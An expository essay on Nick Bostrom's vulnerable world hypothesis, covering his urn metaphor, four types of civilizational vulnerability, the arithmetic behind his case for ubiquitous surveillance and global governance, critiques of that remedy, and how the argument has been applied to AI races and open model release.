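# Global surveillance and preventive governance as remedies for a vulnerable world

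## What it means for the world to be vulnerable

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technological development continues, it will at some point give humanity capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world's political order changes a great deal first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and stated it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in *Global Policy*. He also claimed that the only general protection would be a global authority able to bind states, together with policing good enough to stop almost every attempt at mass destruction before it happens, which would require surveillance of everybody. This remedy drew wide press coverage and strong objections. The case for it depends on the hypothesis, which in turn depends on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

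### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and many have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. European ships and weapons destroyed societies in the Americas and Tasmania, but those societies had not invented them. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball more to luck than to careful policy, and he notes that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

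Bostrom admits that his urn metaphor is crude. Researchers often have some inkling of a technology's dangers before they develop it, so he suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour. He also suggests tying some of the balls together with elastic bands and replacing the single careful hand with a crowd of scuffling prospectors. The textures matter for policy because people can choose to draw the protective balls first only if they have some idea of a ball's colour beforehand.

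Bostrom illustrates what a black ball might be like with the history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, had been enough.

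Szilard would have to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, and he could hardly do that without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Suppose that he and Einstein win over President Roosevelt, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. University departments close. Some of the physicists who have lost their field work out what the danger was, and a few of them tell colleagues to show off or publish in protest at the ban. Spies carry the secret abroad, where other scientists would have found it anyway. Governments could then try to control the materials, but metal is everywhere and broken glass would lie about the landscape for a long time. In Bostrom's optimistic version, nihilists, extortionists and people who merely want to see what would happen destroy many cities, and the authorities enforce a ban on glass and batteries with informers,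 house raids and execution on the spot. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as the survivors relearn how to make sheet glass and electricity.

Nuclear weapons are hard to make because of physics, not human choice. Nine states have them today and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group ever has. Bostrom partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation work for this limited spread. But inspectors have had scarce materials to guard, and they would not have had any in the "easy nukes" world.

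### The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will sooner or later attain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and describes it by three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is also limited, since no reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives are diverse.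 Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers disorder within states. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and he counts this as a degree of anarchy, tolerable only because one murderer can do so little damage. The word "sufficiently" in the hypothesis is deliberately loose because how far a society would have to move from the default condition depends on the danger it faces.

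Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population is about 1.2 billion people today, and it is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The economic threshold is also beyond anything on record. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

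He sets the bar below human extinction because he wants to know when a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change, and a catastrophe could do that without causing extinction. People who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it, he says, if nothing else could stop the occasional destruction of whole regions, and people who value living in a sovereign state might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. He also mentions a version of the hypothesis that concerns only existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The lower bar makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also means that its truth would justify less, since a civilization that has lost 15 per cent of its people may well recover, while a tyranny may be permanent.

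"Technology" here includes scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies, as well as machines. A vulnerability opens when, for example, someone finds an easy way to make a nuclear bomb, and it closes if people later find an affordable defence or lose the ability to make the bomb. If no defence is possible and the knowledge is not lost, the world stays vulnerable permanently. The only protection left is what Bostrom calls stabilization, which means changing the world order enough that the vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe.

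### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom classifies possible black balls by how they would lead to disaster. In Type-1, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that people in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. His model for this type is the "easy nukes" story. No single bomber in that story could devastate civilization, because building hundreds of bombs and carrying them to hundreds of cities would still be a formidable job. But hundreds of bombers acting independently could, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that there would be hundreds.

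The reasoning is close to a law of large numbers. If *N* people are able to carry out an attack, and each independently has a small probability *p* of doing so, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is roughly e^(−*pN*). With an illustrative *p* of one in a million, the chance that no attack happens is about 90 per cent if a hundred thousand people are capable, and about one in 22,000 if ten million are. The two cases differ only in how many people have the means. Assuming independence is also optimistic because, as Bostrom notes, one spectacular attack would give many other people the idea.

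A Type-1 vulnerability exists where it is extremely easy to do moderate harm or moderately easy to do extreme harm. Bostrom illustrates this with two imagined technologies, each of which takes five semi-skilled people a year to produce. In "moderately easy nukes", the team ends up with one bulky device of a few kilotons. Terrorist organizations would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably escape, and he doubts that this quite amounts to a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the team produces a biological agent that kills billions after release at a single point. He expects civilization to fall within a few years in this case, since only one group anywhere has to succeed, and he notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. A weapon that killed a million people each time would have to go off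 about 1,200 times to reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths (though economic collapse might well come sooner), while the pathogen would have to be released only once.

In Type-2a the danger comes from a few powerful actors with ordinary motives. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", is a Cold War with different weapons technology. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning that either could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, largely because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. Bostrom supposes instead that submarines are easy to track, that one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider radius than it really does, and that nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would survive more or less intact and the other would be destroyed, so a government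 that did not want war might still attack for fear that the other would strike first. Scholars dispute how close the real Cold War came to nuclear war. Bostrom cites one estimate that puts the probability of avoiding it below 50 per cent, as well as the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who hold that the risk was always very low.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, millions of people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might be facing a rise of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. If fossil fuels were also cheaper, clean energy more expensive and geoengineering unworkable, ordinary driving, heating and farming would devastate civilization without anybody choosing that result. Bostrom concedes in a note that human civilization could probably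 never have arisen on so sensitive a planet, since the much higher carbon dioxide levels of the distant past would presumably have disrupted the evolution of complex life. A more plausible alternative, he suggests, involves chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer. They are also potent greenhouse gases, and might have been useful to industry on a far larger scale.

These cases differ from Type-1 in motive. Only a very unusual person would blow up a city at the cost of his own life, so the Type-1 problem is that too many people have the means. Launching first in a crisis, or burning cheap coal, appeals to ordinary people. Better domestic policing does little when the government itself is the danger, so the incentives between states would have to change.

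In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and using it devastates civilization by accident, without anyone having bad motives or bad incentives. Bostrom's first candidate comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. In 1954 scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that the isotope lithium-7 would contribute nothing. If the mistake had been in the earlier calculation, and the atmosphere had been flammable, life on Earth would have ended in 1945. Bostrom calls this scenario "Castle Bravissimo".

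Bostrom then decides that the first nuclear test is not a clean example of Type-0. Suppose the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have tested anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, and a disaster caused by that rivalry would be Type-2a. A Type-0 disaster requires plain bad luck, meaning that the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been perfectly coordinated, because they believed it would do more good than harm. His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. According to published analyses, the chance of this is negligible. He worries more about a hidden flaw in the analysis, like the one that made the Castle Bravo prediction wrong.

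### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. That seems right, because having drawn no black ball so far is some evidence against an urn full of them but very little against an urn that holds one. The claim's weakness makes it hard to refute but also limits its use. It requires only that a black ball be drawn "at some point", so one ten thousand years away would make it true without giving anyone much reason to reorganize the police this century. Anyone who wants to act on it also needs a view about which technologies are dangerous and how soon they will come.

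The hypothesis predicts devastation only if technology keeps advancing and the semi-anarchic default condition persists. People might change either, so it does not imply that civilization is doomed. Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to adopt the surveillance and global governance he describes, though other reasons may outweigh it. He does not say whether the world should adopt them, all things considered, and he acknowledges leaving aside most of the case against them.

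### Forerunners

The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has an entry on the hypothesis that traces an early expression of it to Bertrand Russell, while noting that versions before Bostrom's lacked a precise definition. In the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima, Russell asked whether it was "possible for a scientific society to continue to exist" or whether it must destroy itself (Hansard, 1945). He was certain that atomic bombs would become both cheaper and far more destructive, and he foresaw a weapon that would use a fission explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen. He did not trust paper prohibitions, because a state preparing for war would lose more by obeying one than by breaking it. He thought the sole holder of atomic energy would have to be an international body strong enough to fight a great power. In Bostrom's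 terms, this is a Type-2a danger with a remedy in global governance. Russell was thinking of governments, and he did not raise the possibility that private citizens might one day make such weapons.

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees argued that the new threats might come less from governments than from individuals and small groups with access to advanced technology, by mistake as well as through terrorism. If millions of people each had a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, he wrote, one person's irrationality or mistake could kill everyone. He put the odds that present civilization would survive the century at no better than even. According to *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review in The Independent, he also publicly bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. The reviewer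 found few solutions in the book beyond narrowing the gap between rich and poor and preparing to tolerate closer surveillance.

Bostrom had already written about the governance half of the problem in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a universal, self-enforcing moral code would all qualify, and any of them could solve global coordination problems such as dangerous arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he warned that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." A failing state today has neighbours that can outcompete it, invade it, take in its refugees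 or show its people a better example, but a singleton would have none. He thought technologies such as better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control might help a singleton to form and then to make itself permanent.

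## The case for ubiquitous surveillance and strong global governance

Bostrom arrives at surveillance and global governance by ruling out the alternatives. A civilization could save itself by restricting technology or by leaving the semi-anarchic default condition, which it could do by changing people's motives, building extremely effective preventive policing or building effective global governance. He argues that restricting technology and changing motives would protect against only some black balls, as would secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and caution, which leaves policing and governance.

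The alternatives do not meet Bostrom's demanding standard, which is a general ability to stabilize the world whatever the next black ball turns out to be. He still recommends several of them because they would help against particular dangers.

### Why the alternatives protect only in part

Giving up technology altogether would work in principle, but Bostrom defines technology so broadly that a ban would have to end almost all invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and he regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. Restraint in a few dangerous areas is more promising. For example, he would like researchers not to work on laser isotope separation. It could allow uranium to be enriched with less energy or in a smaller plant, which would weaken one of the main barriers to making a bomb, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that.

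This is an application of differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones so that defences arrive first. It makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because a society is safer if it gets the defence before the weapon. Bostrom rejects the excuse, sometimes made by scientists doing dangerous work, that someone else would do it anyway. He argues that a scientist who made no difference to the date of a discovery would be wasting his time, and that even a month's delay could matter if the world runs a serious risk in every month without a defence. But some weapons may be much easier to build than any defence against them, even when technology has advanced as far as it can go, and the principle can only delay the danger from those.

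Changing people's motives would help most when only a few actors matter. In a Type-2a vulnerability, such as "safe first strike", the actors may be two superpowers or a handful of states, and the danger would be much smaller if they were as friendly as Finland and Sweden. Bostrom thinks this would be hard to achieve, but easier than reforming nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, the danger comes from too many people acting on ordinary motives. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it some fraction of their annual income, but civilization falls if half the world's population takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. That fits how little most people give to global charity, although he allows that people may sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to do good. If a dramatic rise in altruism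 doubled the saving needed to tempt them from 1 to 2 per cent, it would avert disaster only when the action saved people between 1 and 2 per cent of their income.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu put more hope in changing people. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012) they argue that human moral psychology, which evolved in small groups, cannot cope with the power of modern technology, and that humanity needs moral enhancement, perhaps by biomedical means. They also think liberal democracies should accept more surveillance. Bostrom cites them in suggesting that a slightly more benevolent population might be readier to support stronger institutions, even if it still contained enough people willing to cause a catastrophe.

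Secrecy can fail because other people can rediscover what one laboratory hides. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the start, wherever it originates, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows defence agencies to bar a patent and order an inventor to keep quiet. Yet several American agencies tried and failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. When some scientists tried to restrain the publication of avian flu research, the dispute may have drawn more attention to the results. Bostrom adds that completely successful suppression might never become public, so the known cases probably make secrecy look less effective than it is.

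Controlling materials has worked for plutonium but would not work for glass, metal and batteries. Even the controls on dangerous pathogens have gaps. American institutions that handle them must assess the staff who will have access, but other countries' rules differ, so a bad actor can look for a country with laxer ones. The rules also focus on physical samples, while the greater danger increasingly lies in information and technique. Deterrence fails because some attackers do not care whether the police catch them.

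Greater caution might prevent a Type-0 accident, but only if no reckless developers followed the careful first one. It would do little to restrain rival states and almost nothing to stop a terrorist. Risk assessment reduces risk only when it leads someone to take another measure, and working out in detail how a catastrophe might happen can create a new danger.

### Why halving the number of attackers achieves so little

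Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, so changing people's motives would achieve little. He states the assumption behind this estimate but leaves out the short calculation.

Let *R* be the number of people who have the means to attack and would do so, and let *K* be the number of attackers it takes to devastate civilization. Devastation follows if *R* is at least as large as *K*. Nobody knows *K* for a weapon that has not been invented. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom thinks it may be roughly as likely that the figure is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody alive. This amounts to spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of *K*, across several orders of magnitude. Halving *R* lowers its logarithm (to base 10) by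 0.3, so it saves civilization only if *K* lies between *R*/2 and *R*. The chance of that is 0.3/3, or 10 per cent, if the possible values of *K* cover three orders of magnitude, and 5 per cent if they cover six. Bostrom's example runs from a million deaths to about eight billion, or 3.9 orders of magnitude, which gives just under 8 per cent.

The estimate assumes that there are enough would-be attackers to make devastation nearly certain before any reduction in their number. When there are few, halving their number reduces the risk much more. In the earlier illustration, one capable person in a million would attack, with a weapon so destructive that one attacker is enough. If ten million people are capable, halving the proportion of willing ones lowers the chance of an attack from 99.995 per cent to 99.3 per cent. If only a hundred thousand are capable, it lowers the chance from 9.5 per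 cent to 4.9 per cent. Bostrom accepts that perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could use a dangerous biological technique for the first few years after its discovery, and that closer screening of job applicants could then reduce the risk appreciably.

The same arithmetic explains why he asks so much of the police. Police who stopped half of all attackers would reduce the risk no more than persuading half of them not to attack. Police who stopped nine in ten would reduce *R* by one order of magnitude, and the risk by about 17 to 33 per cent. They would have to stop 999 in every thousand to remove between half and all of the risk. Combinations of weaker measures do badly too. Four independent measures that each stopped half of the attackers would together let through one in sixteen, but remove only 20 to 40 per cent of the risk.

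This is the best reason to doubt that a patchwork of partial measures could replace near-perfect policing, and it depends heavily on the even spread. If the most destructive weapons are also likely to be the hardest to make, they deserve less weight and far fewer people could use them, so partial measures would work better. Bostrom defends the even spread only as a reasonable way to represent wide uncertainty.

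### The High-tech Panopticon

To prevent a Type-1 catastrophe, a state would have to watch its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. How feasible this is depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer could distinguish them from innocent activity. Bostrom thinks a state could already stabilize a considerable part of the Type-1 range by making full use of existing technology. To illustrate a very intensive system, he sketches a "High-tech Panopticon", a name that recalls Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

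"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a hypothetical system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex staffed around the clock. There a "freedom officer" reviews the feed and can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view. If that is not enough, the officer can send an inspector, a rapid response unit or a drone. The police may arrest the few who refuse to stop after repeated warnings.

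In Bostrom's sketch, people may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. The software automatically blurs intimate parts of the body and can withhold faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other software and other people watch the officers to prevent abuse. Encryption does not hide messages from the authorities, who can see whatever a person types and whatever appears on the screen. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of everything a government might do with such a system.

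He is flexible about the details. Glasses could replace the necklace, and ordinary citizens could take over some of the officers' work. In one variant, the system sends an anonymized feed to a hundred randomly chosen people. If at least ten of them think it deserves investigation, the system restores the identity and forwards the feed to the authorities. A more limited version would tag only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". That would cost less and spare most people the monitoring, but it would work only if the authorities already knew whom to list.

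### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if the cost of watching one person for a year fell to around US$140, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not estimate what the system would actually cost. Whether his percentage is right depends on how GDP is measured. At $140 each, monitoring the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), which makes the claim slightly wrong, but 0.8 per cent at purchasing-power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries.

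By 2025 there were about 8.2 billion people, and world output had reached about $117 trillion at market rates and a little over $200 trillion at purchasing-power parity. At $140 each, the bill would be just under 1 per cent of output on the first measure and a little under 0.6 per cent on the second. American prices have risen by about a quarter since 2019, which raises the figure to about $175 each and the shares to about 1.2 and 0.7 per cent. Market rates are probably the fairer measure for cameras, chips and data centres, which sell at similar prices everywhere, and purchasing-power parity is fairer for the wages of officers and police. Governments could afford the bill on either measure, since they spend more than 2 per cent of world output on their armed forces.

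The wage bill would depend on how often the software raised a false alarm. If it sent each person's feed to an officer for five minutes a month, each person would take up an hour of an officer's time a year, and the world would need about four million officers working 2,000 hours each. That would still be affordable, but a system that raised false alarms much more often might not be.

Bostrom suggests that at $140 per person the system would plausibly save money overall, even if nobody ever invented a black ball. It could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime, and with them much of the cost of police, courts and prisons. It might also encourage useful practices that a lack of trust between strangers now inhibits. He notes that all of this assumes the system works as intended.

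He sees two ways societies might come to accept it. They might drift into it as people adopted one convenient device after another, until only a small further step remained. Or a visible danger might frighten governments into a crash programme. He expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, if that would prevent another attack. That would roughly mean detaining everyone whom unreliable indicators gave a little over a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. But he doubts that there would be the will to act against a danger that gave no such spectacular warnings, and in those cases the public would have the least reason to trust a government's word that the danger was real.

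### Which dangers need which remedy

Surveillance matters most for Type-1 vulnerabilities, where the threat comes from individuals whom the police have to stop before they act. In "worse global warming", a Type-2b case, a government could punish polluters afterward, and it would not matter much if a few escaped, since emissions build up slowly. The difficulty would be getting enough states to adopt the rules. Some other Type-2b cases might need much stronger policing. Bostrom imagines a mob that keeps growing because it kills anyone who refuses to join, or a financial invention that makes organized crime far easier to expand.

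Bostrom's remedy for Type-2a vulnerabilities is global governance, and he thinks better domestic surveillance might even do harm. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better monitoring could make arms treaties easier to verify, but Bostrom thinks it equally plausible that stronger states that cannot reliably settle their disputes would be more dangerous to one another. He says effective global governance would make "safe first strike" trivial to solve. The global authority would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect the states as intrusively as necessary, or it would keep its own arsenal in case one of them cheated.

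That solution is trivial only because it assumes an authority able to disarm the great powers. Such an authority would already have solved the problem that made them dangerous, and the paper does not explain how it would come into being. Whether states would ever agree to one, and how quickly, is a separate question.

In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a later essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Bostrom and van der Merwe equated effective global governance with a singleton. They wrote that this could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon, or a very robust system of cooperation between states, and took no position on which would be best.

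Bostrom was blunter about the hegemon in the original paper. It would be enough for his argument if one superpower became so dominant that, in a dire enough emergency, it could impose a stabilization scheme on everybody else. The argument concerns only whether somebody can prevent the catastrophe, so the superpower would not need to act legitimately or with anyone's consent, though Bostrom notes that legitimacy may be desirable for other reasons. A hegemon could also act faster because it would not have to negotiate. In a note he adds that a power able to impose such a scheme would already amount to a weak or latent form of global governance. Most people who favour world government on other grounds would not count that as a success.

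The capacities he argues for have narrow purposes. The police need only be able to suppress activities that a very large majority strongly condemns, and the global authority need only settle disputes that would lead to devastation if left unresolved. It would not have to harmonize taxes or enforce human rights. It is doubtful that anyone could limit the capacities to these purposes, since cameras that can recognize a bomb could also be used to monitor political meetings.

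Some dangers require both remedies together, and these give the argument its most controversial implication.

### The state that refuses

Suppose that one release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions of people. An attacker in any state could then kill people everywhere, so the world would be only as safe as its least watchful state. Bostrom concludes that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens. Even if a state were otherwise well governed and refused to build it because it valued personal freedom or its constitution protected privacy, he would call that state a "delinquent member of the international community". He compares it with a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but says it would endanger other countries far more.

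A country that accepts more burglary for the sake of privacy bears the consequences itself, but a country with 1 per cent of the world's population that accepted a small chance of a global plague would suffer roughly 1 per cent of any deaths and impose the rest on people who had no say. Liberal principles do not obviously protect the second choice, since most liberals allow states to restrict conduct that seriously endangers others.

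Bostrom says in the paper that other states "certainly would have ground for complaint". In the later essay, Bostrom and van der Merwe went further, saying that a global institution would have to compel every state to do its part. This does not follow from the complaint alone, since compulsion might mean war with a nuclear power, which could itself devastate civilization. The case also depends on there being no other way to prevent an attack. Bostrom allows for "whatever other mechanisms" would stop malicious use with virtually perfect reliability, so on his view a state that could keep dangerous pathogens out of everyone's reach without watching everyone would not be delinquent.

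In a 2018 book chapter that Bostrom cites, the philosopher Émile Torres starts from a similar worry but is more pessimistic about states. Torres argues that the technologies that arm individuals also weaken states' ability to enforce the law, so more surveillance by existing governments would not be enough. Torres sees a global authority run by a friendly superintelligence as the only plausible solution.

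### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom thinks that if we wait to act until an actual black ball comes into view, it will probably be too late. During the Cold War, both sides accepted that nuclear weapons threatened them with annihilation, and getting rid of most of the weapons would have reduced the danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom allows that a greater danger might have produced a greater will to cooperate, but he would not stake civilization on it, because a worse weapon might also give states stronger reasons to cheat.

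International agreement may also take too long. States need years to explain an agreement, negotiate it and set up the institutions, and by the time one reluctant government has come round, another may have changed its mind. Protection could be needed much sooner than that after a danger becomes obvious. Bostrom says it could even be needed before the danger becomes obvious, if people can plausibly deny the danger or if nobody can explain it publicly without teaching others how to cause it.

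A surveillance system would also take years to build. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory has published a paper in *Science* and that a blogger is about to explain how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only hours or days to introduce intense social control. He therefore suggests building the capacity for surveillance and interception in advance but using only a small part of it at first.

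Bostrom concedes that a surveillance system on standby would carry some of the dangers of one in use. He quotes a 2013 Cato Institute piece by Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police activated only with a warrant and used scrupulously for many years. Sanchez warned that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if it fell into the wrong hands. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building the system is a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. He hopes that technical and institutional safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, might reduce the risk, but he leaves open how likely they are to succeed.

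His more interesting reply is that building the system might make totalitarianism *less* likely. If well-intentioned people don't design a relatively safe system in calm times, frightened or ill-intentioned people might build a more dangerous one during a crisis. He offers no evidence for this, and the opposite is also possible. He acknowledges in a note that a well-designed system could make surveillance respectable and give less scrupulous governments a model to copy.

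The standby proposal also has a practical weakness. Bostrom says that nobody could make a system like the Panopticon fully reliable overnight. Its builders could learn whether it was reliable only by running it on large numbers of real people, and a government could switch it on within hours only if people already had the tags. A system that could meet his deadline would therefore have to be in fairly wide use beforehand, and standby would differ from operation mostly in what the authorities let themselves do with the recordings. A version that watched only laboratories and their suppliers could probably run at full strength all the time, because it would observe so few people, but it would protect against fewer dangers.

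### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom calls his conclusion a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, and says that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. That strength should also depend on the probability that the remedy would work and that nothing less drastic would, so a person could think the hypothesis quite likely and still find the reason weak.

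Bostrom says little about the downsides, but he warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak, and he lists some of them. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and people who thought everything they did was recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He weighs these risks against benefits unrelated to black balls, including less crime, milder punishments, an end to wars between states and more help for the global poor.

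Readers have often missed the limits of Nick Bostrom's argument. At the TED conference in April 2019, Futurism reported, he acknowledged "huge downsides and indeed massive risks" in mass surveillance and global governance. Futurism's writer still concluded that he seemed to prefer constant surveillance to the end of civilization. That fairly describes his view if those are the only two options, but "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" does not claim that they are.

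Bostrom's claim that mass surveillance would be necessary is conditional on the possibility of an invention that puts mass destruction within anyone's reach. In a discussion of the EA Forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one commenter rightly objected that critics often misread him on this, but described the condition too narrowly, as a biological black ball that could kill billions in a single use. The summary for policymakers in Bostrom's paper says that civilization would need ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance to have a *general* capacity to deal with such inventions, which covers every weapon of this kind and not only his example of synthetic biology.

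His practical advice is modest. He suggests starting with the areas where black balls seem most likely, above all biotechnology, by tracking equipment better, requiring background checks in some laboratories and setting stricter rules for suppliers. But he adds that these steps cover only some of the dangers and may not last. He says anyone able to influence policing or global governance more deeply should remember that fundamental changes in those two areas may be the only general protection.

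His later remarks are even more tentative. According to Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he thinks that AI and biotechnology are "still at least a little bit off" from making civilization vulnerable in this way. He guesses that more cooperation between the major powers would be better, but the form he proposes is mild and falls far short of a singleton. Chinese investors would buy shares in American AI companies, and American investors in Chinese ones, so that each side gains something from the other's success.

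Bostrom discussed surveillance at greater length in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, a conversation with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg about his book *Deep Utopia*. He pointed out that governments have been able to record everyone's calls and messages for decades but needed a human analyst to read each person's. He thought current AI could analyse what everybody says and writes and infer what they think of the government. A government could combine this with a social credit system that penalized the wrong opinions. When Greenberg asked him to describe a good version of a world where everyone is watched, Bostrom compared it to a kibbutz or a small village, where people know a lot about one another and a cheat cannot move on to the next victim. He said that his gut sympathies were with "the punks" who defy the state, but that on reflection he did not know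 what would make the future go best.

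## How the argument has been applied to artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence has three roles in the vulnerable world argument. It may itself be a black ball. It could make surveillance of everybody affordable by doing the monitoring. It could also govern, as a singleton or as the tool of one, and enforce safety on everyone else. People can accept one of these roles and reject the others. Most writers on AI risk treat AI as the danger, and their proposals mainly concern chips, data centres and laboratories rather than surveillance of the public.

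### AI as a black ball

Bostrom wrote little about AI as a danger in 2019. He listed it, with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones, among the technologies that might one day give states strong incentives to use them destructively. In a note, he also discussed a race to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. This is a Type-2a vulnerability because the developers have ordinary motives and take the risk out of fear of their rivals.

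*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. Having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger. The danger also increases as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to give up safety. The teams in the model cannot make binding agreements, so the result suggests that disclosure without any agreement could make a race worse, but it is not evidence against transparency that helps to enforce a treaty.

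AI could also bring Bostrom's "safe first strike" closer without itself being a weapon of mass destruction. He notes that advances in sensors, data processing, AI and drones already threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially that of states with small arsenals.

A widely available model would fit Type-1 if it gave ordinary people the skills of a weapons specialist. In the earlier arithmetic, it would increase *N*, the number of people able to attack, without changing *p*, the chance that any one of them would. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which holds that building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they say that openly releasing highly capable models would drastically increase the risk from malicious actors, for instance by helping them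 develop biological weapons. Researchers have only begun to measure how much models actually help such actors.

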